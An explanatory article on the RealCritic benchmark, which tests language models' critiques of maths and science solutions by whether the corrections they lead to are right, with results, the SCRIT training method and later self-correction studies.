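# RealCritic: testing a language model's critiques by the corrections they lead to

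## How RealCritic tests a critic

RealCritic is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well a large language model can find and repair the faults in a proposed solution to a problem. Tang, Li, Xiao and colleagues presented it in the paper *RealCritic* in January 2025. They work mainly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and in the Qwen team, which builds Alibaba's language models.

RealCritic gives the model under test, called the critic, a problem and a solution that may be right or wrong. The critic writes a critique, which either explains what is wrong with the solution and why, or finds that the solution is right. The critique includes a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". The critic then writes a correction, which is a new solution with its own final answer. RealCritic grades the critic by that answer.

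The authors are interested in critiques because a model that can spot flaws can improve its own answers and give useful feedback on answers from elsewhere. A companion paper from the same group and month, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds a second reason. It describes SCRIT, a method for training a model to critique, and uses RealCritic as one of its tests. It starts from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker models, can check the work of AI systems that may be more capable than they are. A model's critique might help people judge answers they can no longer judge unaided.

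### Verdict scoring and correction scoring

A critique has no answer key, because two critics can describe the same mistake in different words, or point out different mistakes, and both can be useful. Researchers have instead graded critiques indirectly, using the answer keys to maths problems and multiple-choice questions.

The simpler way to do this is verdict scoring, in which a critique counts as good if its verdict is right. The grader compares the proposed solution's answer with the key, which settles whether the solution is right, and then checks whether the critic's verdict agrees. The RealCritic authors call this open-loop evaluation. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, scored 17 models this way on about 3,800 responses to questions from 15 datasets. (An older benchmark of the same name is separate work.) Their measure is the F1 score. It combines precision, the share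 of the responses the critic called wrong that really were wrong, with recall, the share of the wrong responses that the critic called wrong:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This formula doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. When Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for only a judgement, it scored higher (69.94 out of 100) than when they prompted it for an analysis (51.44). A critic can also score well by calling every response wrong. About 51.6% of the CriticBench responses are wrong, so such a critic would have a precision of 0.516 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 score of roughly 68. When the prompt included worked examples, only GPT-4 scored higher than that.

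*RealCritic* argues that a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, and supports this with a human study of CriticBench critiques. It proposes correction scoring, which it calls closed-loop evaluation. A critique counts as good if the correction that follows it reaches the right answer. CriticBench also tests corrections, using a second prompt that gives the model its critique and asks for a revised answer. But it scores the accuracy of those revisions separately, and still scores the critique by its verdict.

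Another method is to grade the text of the critique directly. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score critiques from 1 to 10 against reference critiques that human experts had reviewed and revised, with the reference fixed at 8. They tested four abilities: giving feedback on one response, comparing two responses, correcting a response, and judging someone else's feedback. The method can be used on many more kinds of task than RealCritic's, including translation and general chat, which have no answer key. But it requires a lot of human labour, and its results depend on the grader. When GPT-4 was given the references, its ratings of critiques had a correlation of 66 with human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. Without the references, the correlation was 47. The average for human raters was 79.

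Correction scoring needs no reference critiques and no model to judge the prose, but it assumes that better critiques lead to better corrections. Lan and colleagues have some evidence for that. They asked the model InternLM2-20B-Chat to revise responses using feedback of three levels of quality. On maths and coding tasks, about 7% of its revisions were right with the poorest feedback, 10% with its own feedback, and 50.5% with feedback that people had checked. The best feedback came from outside the model, whereas in RealCritic the same model writes both the critique and the new solution.

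### The formula and the three modes

Write p for a problem, a for its reference answer, s for the proposed solution and π for the model under test. In a single output the model writes a critique c and then a correction t. Its score is the expected share of problems whose correction is right:

Score(π) = E[ 1{answer(t) = a} ], with (c, t) ~ π( · | p, s)

E is the average over the test items and the outputs the model might produce. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the correction's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If 120 corrections are right on a dataset of 200 items, the score is 60%. For verdict scoring, the condition inside the braces would instead be that the verdict in c agrees with whether answer(s) = a.

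A critique affects the RealCritic score only through its influence on the text the model writes next, because the critique does not appear inside the braces of the formula.

RealCritic has three modes, which differ in the origin of s and in the number of rounds. In cross-critique, s comes from a fixed collection of solutions by other models, so every critic faces the same material. In self-critique the model first answers the problem itself, and s is that answer:

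s ~ π( · | p)

In this first step, called direct solving, the model reasons step by step without seeing an earlier solution. The researchers also record the direct-solving score separately, which gives a natural baseline for self-critique. A model that solves 80% of the problems directly can gain at most 20 points by critiquing its own work, and it can lose up to 80 by changing right answers to wrong ones. Self-critique therefore tests each model differently, because each starts with its own mix of right and wrong solutions.

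In iterative critique the conversation goes on for several rounds. In round k the model sees the problem, the original solution and everything it wrote in earlier rounds, and it produces a new critique and a new correction:

(c_k, t_k) ~ π( · | p, s, c_1, t_1, …, c_{k−1}, t_{k−1})

The score after k rounds uses the answer in t_k. The original solution can be the model's own or another model's, and in either case the scripts in the *RealCritic* code repository let the user set the number of rounds.

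### The test set

RealCritic uses eight existing datasets of problems with definite answers. Five are mainly mathematical and three mainly scientific. The problems range from primary-school arithmetic to the international Olympiad level of *OlympiadBench* (2024).

| Dataset | What it asks |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems |
| MATH | Advanced mathematics problems |
| College Math | Undergraduate mathematics |
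| Minerva Math | Scientific problems that call for calculation |
| OlympiadBench | Competition-level problems |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science questions |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, multiple choice |
| MMLU-STEM | Multiple-choice questions in science, technology, engineering and maths |

For cross-critique, RealCritic uses solutions collected from a range of models. It excludes every question that all the models solved. Such a question supplies no genuine wrong solution and would do little to separate good critics from poor ones. Removing these questions also makes the test harder than the datasets it draws on, so a model's score on the GSM8K part of RealCritic is not comparable with its published score on GSM8K.

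The finished set has 2,093 items, 1,044 with a right solution and 1,049 with a wrong one. The near-even split limits what a critic can gain by rubber-stamping, which is the term Tang and colleagues use in their paper on SCRIT for approving a flawed solution without really examining it. A critic that approved everything in RealCritic and copied out the answers would score 49.9%. This is a useful baseline for cross-critique, since a critic that scores lower has done worse than one that changes nothing. A critic that condemned everything would get credit only for the right answers it produced, both on the 1,049 problems with wrong solutions and on the 1,044 that were already right.

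Most problems had more than one candidate solution, and RealCritic chose between them by the strength of the model that wrote them. It took wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed on the problem and right solutions from the weakest model that had solved it. The rule is meant to select solutions that are hard to judge. A strong model's mistake tends to be subtle and surrounded by competent work. A weak model's right solution is more likely to be clumsy or roundabout, so the critic has to follow the argument to see that it holds.

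In CriticEval, human annotators sorted the errors in model responses into obvious, complex and subtle ones. Subtle errors made up 48% of the errors in high-quality responses but only 9% in low-quality ones, and the average score for models' written feedback fell from 5.14 on low-quality responses to 4.66 on high-quality ones. Lan and colleagues add, however, that subtle errors are usually easier to fix than complex ones once found. If the same holds in RealCritic, using strong models' mistakes makes errors harder to find but may make them easier to fix, and correction scoring measures only the combined effect.

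The rule also works against a critic that judges solutions by their polish. As far as each problem allows, RealCritic takes its wrong solutions from the better writers and its right ones from the worse, so such a critic will tend to err on both. In ordinary use, the same critic could do fairly well, because polished work is more often right than clumsy work.

### The prompts and settings

Following the critique prompt, the critic checks each step of the proposed solution in order and stops at the first error, because everything after it may rest on the mistake. It then states its verdict and, if the verdict is "incorrect", the number of the step where the error occurs. Finally, it writes a correction, keeping the steps before the error unchanged and rewriting the rest through to a final answer.

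The SCRIT paper represents almost the same object, which it calls a critique, as a triple (e, l, t), where e is the list of comments on individual steps, l is the conclusion and t is the correction. The conclusion l is a pair consisting of a 1 or 0 for whether the solution is right and the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. SCRIT therefore counts the correction as part of the critique. In RealCritic it helps to keep the two separate, because the score comes from the correction but is meant to measure the critique.

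The instruction to keep the earlier steps ties the correction to the solution under review. A critic that ignores the solution and answers the problem from the beginning violates this instruction, but the formula still gives it the same credit for a right answer. The code includes an optional check of whether outputs comply.

For later rounds of iterative critique, the researchers use a short follow-up prompt that opens with "Are you sure your critic is correct?" ("critic" here means critique). The model then critiques and corrects again. The question contains no new information about the problem, and the model gets it whether its last answer was right or wrong, so a good critic has to check its own work to decide whether to keep its correction or change it.

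The researchers ran every model except o1-mini at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness by making a model always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They capped these models' outputs at 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. OpenAI's o1-mini ran on its default settings. It was the only reasoning model in the comparison, meaning a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The other models had to fit their step-by-step checking, verdict and rewritten solution into 2,048 tokens, while o1-mini's reasoning before its answer did not have to fit within that limit. Differences between o1-mini's results and the others' may therefore partly reflect how much each model could write.

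### A worked example

One example in *RealCritic* concerns a cube with edges of length 37. Square holes of side 1 run through it from the centre of each face to the centre of the opposite face, and the problem asks for the total surface area, including inside the holes. The proposed solution gives 9,102.

That number is easy to reconstruct. The six faces of a solid cube have an area of 6 × 37² = 8,214. A hole of length 37 with four walls of width 1 has an inner area of 4 × 37 = 148. Six such holes add 888, for a total of 9,102.

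The critique finds two faults in this. The cube has three tunnels and not six, because each tunnel opens on two opposite faces. The tunnels also meet at the centre of the cube, where they overlap, so part of each wall is missing. The verdict is "incorrect", and the correction reads

8,214 − 6 + 432 = 8,640

The 6 is the area the openings remove from the outer faces, one unit per face. The printed correction skips the steps that lead to 432, but the geometry is a standard competition exercise. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1982 AMC 12 Problem 16* solves the same problem for a smaller cube: each tunnel has four inner walls, and a perpendicular tunnel removes the central unit of each wall. Here that leaves 36 of the 37 units on each wall, so the three tunnels have an inner area of 3 × 4 × 36 = 432.

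Verdict scoring gives this critique full marks because the critic correctly called the proposed answer wrong. Correction scoring also gives it full marks, because the corrected answer, 8,640, is right. The two methods give different scores when the critique is worse. The first row of the table below is the paper's example, and the other rows are invented variations on it.

| What the critic does | Verdict | Final answer | Verdict scoring | Correction scoring |
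| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the wrong number of tunnels and the overlap | incorrect | 8,640 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the wrong number of tunnels, misses the overlap | incorrect | 8,652 | 1 | 0 |
| Complains only about the area of the outer faces | incorrect | 9,096 | 1 | 0 |
| Approves the solution | correct | 9,102 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the critic counts three tunnels but gives each wall its full length, which makes 3 × 4 × 37 = 444 and a total of 8,652. In the third, it subtracts the six openings from 9,102 but leaves in the six imaginary tunnels. Verdict scoring gives both critiques the same score as the paper's critique. Correction scoring gives them a lower score, but it scores the critic that found most of the errors the same as the one that approved the solution, since both end with a wrong number.

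## What the models scored

*RealCritic* reports scores for six models from 2024. Five are standard (non-reasoning) models: Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, Mistral AI's Mistral-Large, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the general and mathematical versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The sixth is the reasoning model o1-mini. The table gives their averages over the eight datasets as percentages and the changes in percentage points.

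| Model | Direct solving | Self-critique | Change from direct | Cross-critique | Gain over 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | +5.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | +5.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +15.6 |

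(Two of the changes are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

All five standard models scored lower after critiquing their own solutions than if they had left them unchanged, and only o1-mini scored higher. When critiquing other models' solutions, all six beat the baseline, o1-mini by the most. The authors see a clear separation between reasoning models and standard ones, since o1-mini did not stand out at solving problems directly. The results on individual datasets support this for cross-critique but make the self-critique result look less reliable.

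### Repairs and breakages

To beat the 50% baseline in cross-critique, which is roughly the score for returning every solution unchanged, a critic has to make more repairs (wrong solutions made right) than breakages (right solutions made wrong):

gain over baseline = (repairs − breakages) / number of items

On MMLU-STEM, GPT-4o received 292 solutions, of which 146 were right. It scored 37.0%, or about 108 right answers. That is a net loss of 38, so it must have replaced at least 38 of the 146 right solutions, about a quarter, with wrong answers. On GSM8K, o1-mini received 273 solutions, of which 136 were right, and finished with about 256 right answers. To gain 120, it must have corrected at least 120 of the 137 wrong solutions, and it can't have replaced more than 17 of the right ones with wrong answers.

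For self-critique the baseline is the model's own direct-solving score. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy in a form that makes the effect of this clear:

change = (1 − a) × r − a × b

Here a is the share of solutions that were right at the start, r is the share of wrong solutions that the critic repairs, and b is the share of right solutions that it spoils. In cross-critique a is about 0.5, so r and b affect the final score about equally. When a model critiques its own solutions and most of them are right, b has a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-72B solved 96.7% of the GSM8K questions directly. If it then spoiled 2% of its right solutions, it would have to repair almost 60% of its wrong ones to keep the same score.

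That only partly explains the poor self-critique scores. Most models repaired their own mistakes on fewer than 5% of items, even though more than half of the standard models' solutions on the harder datasets were wrong. In cross-critique, models repaired mistakes on 30% to 45% of items on ARC and GSM8K.

### Does o1-mini really improve its own answers?

The average gain of 3.3 points for o1-mini comes from two datasets, ARC (+19.4) and College Math (+24.0). The average change on the other six is −2.9 points.

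Its direct-solving scores on those two datasets are strangely low. It scored 68.1% on ARC, where every other model scored at least 86.7%, and 20.1% on College Math, where the others scored at least 40.1%. A model that came first on OlympiadBench is unlikely to be that bad at primary-school science questions. After self-critique it scored 87.5% and 44.1%, about the same as the other models. On College Math, the percentages work out to 68 wrong answers corrected and one right answer made wrong.

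It's plausible that o1-mini often had the right answer the first time but wrote it in a form the grading program couldn't recognise. The critique prompt has a much stricter template, so the program would be able to read the second answer and would count it as a repair. This is an inference from the table, since the paper doesn't explain the low scores.

Later work has found the same effect in other models. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated changes of answer from changes in whether the grader could read the answer. When the small model Qwen3.5-9B reviewed its answers to MMLU questions, its accuracy rose by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions where the grader could read both answers. When the researchers forced the text the model had already written to end in a valid option letter, both before and after the review, the gain shrank to 5.3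 points. Most of their models were small, and they did not test o1-mini, so their results make the formatting explanation more credible but do not prove it.

Formatting probably doesn't explain all of o1-mini's improvement. On MATH, its direct score of 81.3% was similar to the other models', and self-critique raised it to 91.4%. On OlympiadBench, self-critique raised its score from 49.4%, already the best, to 55.8%. None of the standard models gained more than 1.5 points on either dataset. The model may well have a real ability to correct itself in mathematics, but the overall average is a bad measure of it, because ARC and College Math inflate the average and large falls on GPQA and MMLU-STEM lower it.

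In cross-critique, o1-mini came first on seven of the eight datasets and a close second on Minerva Math. This result does not depend on its direct scores, because all critics start from the same collected solutions. However, the settings described earlier allowed o1-mini to reason at greater length than the other models.

### The falls on GPQA and MMLU-STEM

Every model lost between 1.0 and 23.1 points on GPQA and between 9.2 and 35.6 on MMLU-STEM when it critiqued its own solutions. In cross-critique, all six models scored below 50% on GPQA, and four did on MMLU-STEM.

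The authors suggest that it is harder to critique work in specialised fields that demand deep subject knowledge. This is reasonable for GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. It fits MMLU-STEM less well. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 86.3% of those questions directly and had only 50.7% right after self-critique, so it evidently knew enough to answer many of the questions it went on to get wrong. (It might still have known too little to check an answer reliably.)

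The prompt is another possible cause. It introduces every item as "a math problem", and its template asks for corrected steps leading to a final answer but doesn't mention answer options. A critic that follows it might work out a number where the grader expects a letter, or might look for mathematical errors in an answer that involves no mathematics. But the standard models lost at most 3.0 points on ARC, which is also multiple choice and used the same prompt. If the prompt is a cause, its effect must depend on something about the harder questions.

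Tang and colleagues used SCRIT, the training method described in the companion paper, to train Qwen2.5-72B on critiques of maths problems alone. Its cross-critique score on MMLU-STEM rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. Maths training is unlikely to have taught it much chemistry or biology, so much of its original weakness there was probably in how it carried out the critique. Its GPQA score went from 31.1% to 29.5%, so the low scores on the two datasets may have different causes.

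A current model doesn't show the collapse on GPQA. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 critique and revise its own answers to the GPQA-Diamond questions, the subset that *RealCritic* also uses. The model's accuracy went from 83.3% to 82.8% when it could stop early, and to 85.4% when it had to continue. Both the model and the prompt differ from *RealCritic*'s, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations, and neither can *RealCritic*'s own results. Rerunning *RealCritic*'s multiple-choice items with a reworded prompt would be an easy first test.

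### Wrong solutions only, and repeated rounds

The researchers also gave three standard models a separate set made up entirely of wrong solutions, and scored each model by the share it repaired. On average, LLaMA-3.1-70B repaired 41.5%, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-72B-Math 37.5%. Results varied widely by benchmark. LLaMA-3.1-70B repaired 85.3% of the wrong solutions on GSM8K but 18.4% on Minerva Math.

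These figures allow a rough estimate of how many right solutions the critics spoil. If LLaMA-3.1-70B also corrected 41.5% of the wrong solutions in the balanced set, those corrections alone would raise its score by about 21 points. Its net gain was only 5.8 points, so it would have lost about 15 points by spoiling roughly 30% of the right solutions. The estimate could be some way off because the two sets contain different solutions, but it shows that a critic can spoil many right solutions and still have a modest net gain.

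Qwen2.5-72B's cross-critique scores should also be read with caution, because it supplied some of the solutions. The rule for choosing wrong solutions favours the strongest model that failed on a problem, and Qwen2.5-72B was among the strongest in the pool. The solutions it critiqued as other models' work may therefore include a fair number of its own errors. LLaMA-3.1-70B may have the same problem, since the pool also included a large LLaMA-3.1 model.

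More rounds of critique did not generally help. LLaMA-3.1-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math declined steadily, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed about level. GPT-4o improved at first in cross-critique but declined in self-critique. Only o1-mini stayed well above its starting point throughout, and it did best in the early rounds.

The wording of the follow-up prompt may be part of the reason. It forbids the model to copy its previous critique, even if that critique was right. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers to yes-or-no reading questions. On average, all five lowered accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers added more new errors than corrections.

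### Training a better critic

SCRIT is an attempt to improve a model's critiques without human critics or a stronger model. Tang and colleagues started with 452,000 maths problems with known answers and had seven models solve them. They kept the problems with at least one right and one wrong solution and capped the number of solutions from each model, which left 665,000 solutions.

Qwen2.5-72B then critiqued each solution with access to a correct reference solution. It first analysed the reference, noting the key concepts and likely pitfalls, then went through the other solution step by step, gave a verdict and wrote a correction. The researchers added the reference because without it the model tended to approve faulty solutions. The same model then checked each correction and discarded the critique if it found an error. About 51% of the critiques survived. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B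 on 170,000 of them, balanced between right and wrong solutions, and removed the reference from the input so that the model would learn to write such critiques without it.

They tested the result on RealCritic, with o1-mini for comparison. Their scores for the untrained model differ slightly from those in *RealCritic*.

| Solutions under critique | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with SCRIT | o1-mini |
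| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All wrong | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Half right, half wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |

The trained model nearly caught up with o1-mini at repairing wrong solutions, but gained much less elsewhere. An extra 10.3 points on wrong solutions should add about 5 points on the balanced set if the model spoils correct solutions as often as before, and the actual gain there was 4.4. SCRIT therefore seems to have taught the model to repair more wrong solutions but not to spoil fewer correct ones. When critiquing its own solutions, the trained model scored 62.9%, slightly below the 64.0% that Qwen2.5-72B scored by direct solving in *RealCritic*, though a gap of about one point between separate runs is weak evidence.

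In a second test, the critic had to name the first wrong step as well as correct the solution. Training raised the model's F1 score on this test from 37.8 to 45.0, still well below o1-mini's 58.9.

*ReCrit* (2026), a later training method, rewards a model for useful corrections and penalises it for giving up right answers under criticism. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49%, while the best of four other training methods reached 41.71%.

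### What newer models do

The models in RealCritic are now old, so its results don't show whether better ones can correct themselves. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities as well as mathematics. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. A model has up to five turns, including its first answer. In self-refinement, it gets no feedback and can stop early.

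Self-refinement improved scores very little. GPT-5 went from 27.5% on the first turn to 29.1% on the fifth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%, the highest score of any model. Changes across all the models ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points. As in RealCritic, reasoning models did better than standard ones, but only slightly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn and mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was sound.

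The results changed a lot when the researchers told the models which checklist items they had failed. GPT-5 reached 79.0% by the fifth turn and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached 75.8% when it saw the full checklist but wasn't told which items it had missed. When the researchers revealed half of the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a response but struggle to identify what needs fixing.

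The checklists can reveal part of the right answer as well as the location of a fault, because the researchers wrote most of them from reference answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave five models much less help, telling them only whether their first answer was right. This was evidently not enough for them to fix most of their wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and a Claude model 37.2%, compared with the 33.3% that random reshuffling would have corrected. GPT-4o was level with chance, and the Mistral and Llama models corrected only about 17%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models.

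Models can leave many errors uncorrected even after detailed feedback. In *CCTU* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools under complicated constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors after such feedback, and every other model corrected fewer than 60%.

Self-correction works better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Such values can be hard to find but are easy to check. All five models improved. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of items. On the multiple-choice part of a general reasoning test, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of items and spoiled 13.25%, which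 lowered its score by 0.5 percentage points.

Training can also make a model better at checking itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to verify its own proofs. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs kept improving with more attempts, up to eight. Results on RefineBench were flat, but most models tested there had no such training, and the answers were often essays. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained from critiquing itself on a set of very hard expert questions, going from 48% to 53%, or to 58% when it could not stop early.

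Two models from the same family can differ greatly in how much they gain from reviewing their own work. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when errors in a simulation undermine the recommendations drawn from it, and then has them review their judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but introduced 15, and gained one point.

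## Does a corrected answer show that the critique was good?

The main evidence against verdict scoring in *RealCritic* is a small human study of how often a critic gives the right verdict for bad reasons. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B critique CriticBench's proposed solutions to 100 problems from the MATH dataset. Graduate students in science and engineering then compared each critique with the reference solution. They checked whether critiques that rightly called a solution wrong had missed the true error, and whether critiques that rightly called a solution correct had still claimed that one of the steps contained an error.

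| Critic's verdict | Rated low quality | Rated high quality | All critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 26.0% | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Wrong | 4.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| Either | 30.1% | 69.9% | 100% |

Verdict scoring passes every critique in the first row, and 32% of those (26.0 / 81.3) were poor. RealCritic instead states that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high-quality ones, but by its own table that share is 86% (26.0 / 30.1). The percentages fit 123 critiques, 100 of them with the right verdict, so the 32% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

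Because of the rubric, 14.6% of the critiques had a wrong verdict but a high rating. When a critic approved a wrong solution, the students faulted it only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so a critique that consistently approved a wrong solution counted as high-quality. This doesn't affect the 32%, but it makes the overall share of high-quality critiques, 69.9%, more or less meaningless.

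The study shows that verdict scoring passes many poor critiques. But the students did not judge any critiques that correction scoring had passed, so the study can't show whether correction scoring passes fewer.

### Re-solving

A poor critique can pass correction scoring if the critic correctly re-solves the problem from scratch, without using its critique or the earlier solution. A strong model may often be able to do this, and its score would then reflect its skill at solving problems.

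RealCritic describes two safeguards against this risk. The prompt tells the critic to keep the steps before the first error. In a separate compliance check, Qwen2.5-32B reads each output and rejects it if the critic solved the problem before critiquing, or found an error but then wrote its own solution instead of correcting it. Expert annotators also read 100 randomly chosen outputs and found that 98% complied, so the authors made the check optional.

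But a model may not write things down in the order it worked them out. This matters most for o1-mini, which had the best critique results, because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning from users. It could solve the problem in that hidden reasoning and then write a critique to fit the answer, and neither Qwen2.5-32B nor the annotators could tell.

There is some evidence that a reasoning model can give the right answer even when its written reasoning is wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning and let them continue. On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to the end of their reasoning and still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake in writing in fewer than 6%. This still happened when the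 researchers hid the question, so they attribute it to hidden error detection rather than to solving the problem again. Either way, the written reasoning doesn't show how the model reached the right answer. Without inserted mistakes, though, the models reached the right answer despite wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases, so this may be uncommon in ordinary use.

*RealCritic* itself contains an example of a right answer after an unhelpful critique. An olympiad problem starts with the equation

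(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 2016) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 2016)

and asks how few factors one can erase, leaving at least one on each side, so that the equation has no real solutions. The proposed answer is 1,008. The critic calls it incorrect and changes it to 2. Asked to reconsider, it again calls the original incorrect and changes the answer to 2,016, which is right.

The paper prints both critiques with some text cut. The printed parts mention "critical errors" and incorrect assumptions without naming a specific one, and each printed correction only restates the conclusion with a new number. A useful critique could have simply pointed out that if the factor (x − k) stays on both sides, then x = k is a solution, so at least one copy of each of the 2,016 factors must be removed, which rules out both 1,008 and 2. Correction scoring gives the first round no credit and the second full credit, although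 the second critique, as printed, is no more informative than the first.

### The comparison with direct solving

The 50% baseline for cross-critique is the score a critic would get by changing nothing. A critic could also discard the solution and solve the problem directly, and the paper's results show how well that would work.

Four of the six models scored lower on average in cross-critique than in direct solving. GPT-4o, for example, scored 55.1% in cross-critique and 58.6% in direct solving, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.2% and 64.0%. LLaMA-3.1-70B was only slightly lower in cross-critique. Mistral-Large and o1-mini scored higher in cross-critique, but o1-mini's direct-solving average includes the two suspiciously low scores discussed earlier.

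GPT-4o scored 5.1 points above the 50% baseline. It would have scored 8.6 points above it if it had ignored the proposed solutions and matched its score from solving the problems directly. A score above 50% therefore doesn't show that a critique helped, because a model can reach it without writing one.

A stricter standard is to beat both baselines on the same dataset. The five standard models did so in only 5 of 40 cases, and never by more than 3.9 points. They all beat 50% on ARC, GSM8K and MATH, but none matched its own direct score. They all beat their direct scores on College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, but most scored close to or below 50%, so they would have done about as well by copying.

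The results for o1-mini are better. Even without the two datasets that have suspicious direct scores, it beat both baselines by 3.8 to 7.3 points on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench. This is the best evidence in the data that reviewing a solution helped, though it can't show that the written critique was responsible.

Low cross-critique scores don't show that the models were re-solving, either. A model that only re-solved the problems should score about the same as it does in direct solving. On ARC, Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 94.3% in direct solving to 72.6% in cross-critique, so either the proposed solutions misled it or the critique prompt made it worse at the task. The scores combine the effects of re-solving, real correction and harm from the solution under review, and separating them takes an experiment with more conditions.

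### What a reviewer gains from a draft

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, ran such an experiment. One model writes a draft answer and a second model, the reviewer, is asked to find its errors and give a better answer. The researchers measured accuracy under four conditions:

- x₁: the first model answers alone.
- x₂: the reviewer sees the question and the draft.
- x₃: the reviewer sees only the question and answers it directly.
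- x₄: the reviewer gets the same review prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft that has the right format and no relevant content.

The improvement from review then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part is the re-solving effect, the difference in ability between the two models. The second is the scaffold effect, the benefit of the review prompt and the draft's format. The third is the content effect, the value of what the draft contains. The table gives accuracy in percent for one pair of models, the weaker GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. The code problems come from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming tasks.

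| Task | Draft by | Draft alone (x₁) | Review of draft (x₂) | Reviewer alone (x₃) | Review of empty draft (x₄) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | weaker model | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| GPQA | stronger model | 89.9 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 30.8 |
| Code | weaker model | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 |
| Code | stronger model | 43.7 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 26.5 |

On GPQA, review raised accuracy from 33.3% to 87.4%, but the reviewer scored 89.9% without seeing the draft. Re-solving accounted for the whole gain, and the content effect was −3.0 points, small enough to be chance. In a second pair, GPT-5-mini reviewed drafts by a small Gemini model, and accuracy rose from 61.6% to 79.3%. Re-solving accounted for 14.6 of those 17.7 points, and the content effect was again not statistically significant.

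The result was different for code. The reviewer did twice as well with an empty program to fill in as it did alone, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. The content of the weak drafts lowered accuracy by 7.9 points compared with the empty ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer kept repairing a badly structured program when it would have done better to start again. In the second pair, the content lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on easy problems and 5.1 on hard ones.

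Strong drafts helped weak reviewers. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.6% with Gemini's drafts and 30.8% with empty ones, so it was using their content. But 89.9% of Gemini's drafts were correct before the review, so GPT-4o-mini also changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

This experiment tested reviews of drafts, not written critiques. On GPQA the reviewer gave only an answer and two short reasons, and on code it returned only a program. The results show that almost all of a large gain from review can come from re-solving the problem, but they don't show that this was true of RealCritic's gains. RealCritic's cross-critique and direct-solving scores roughly correspond to x₂ and x₃. RealCritic has no equivalent of x₄, so it can't separate the effect of a solution's content from that of the prompt and format.

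### Separating the critic from the corrector

In RealCritic, the same model writes the critique and the new solution. Using a different model for each would let researchers change the critique while keeping the model that writes the solution the same.

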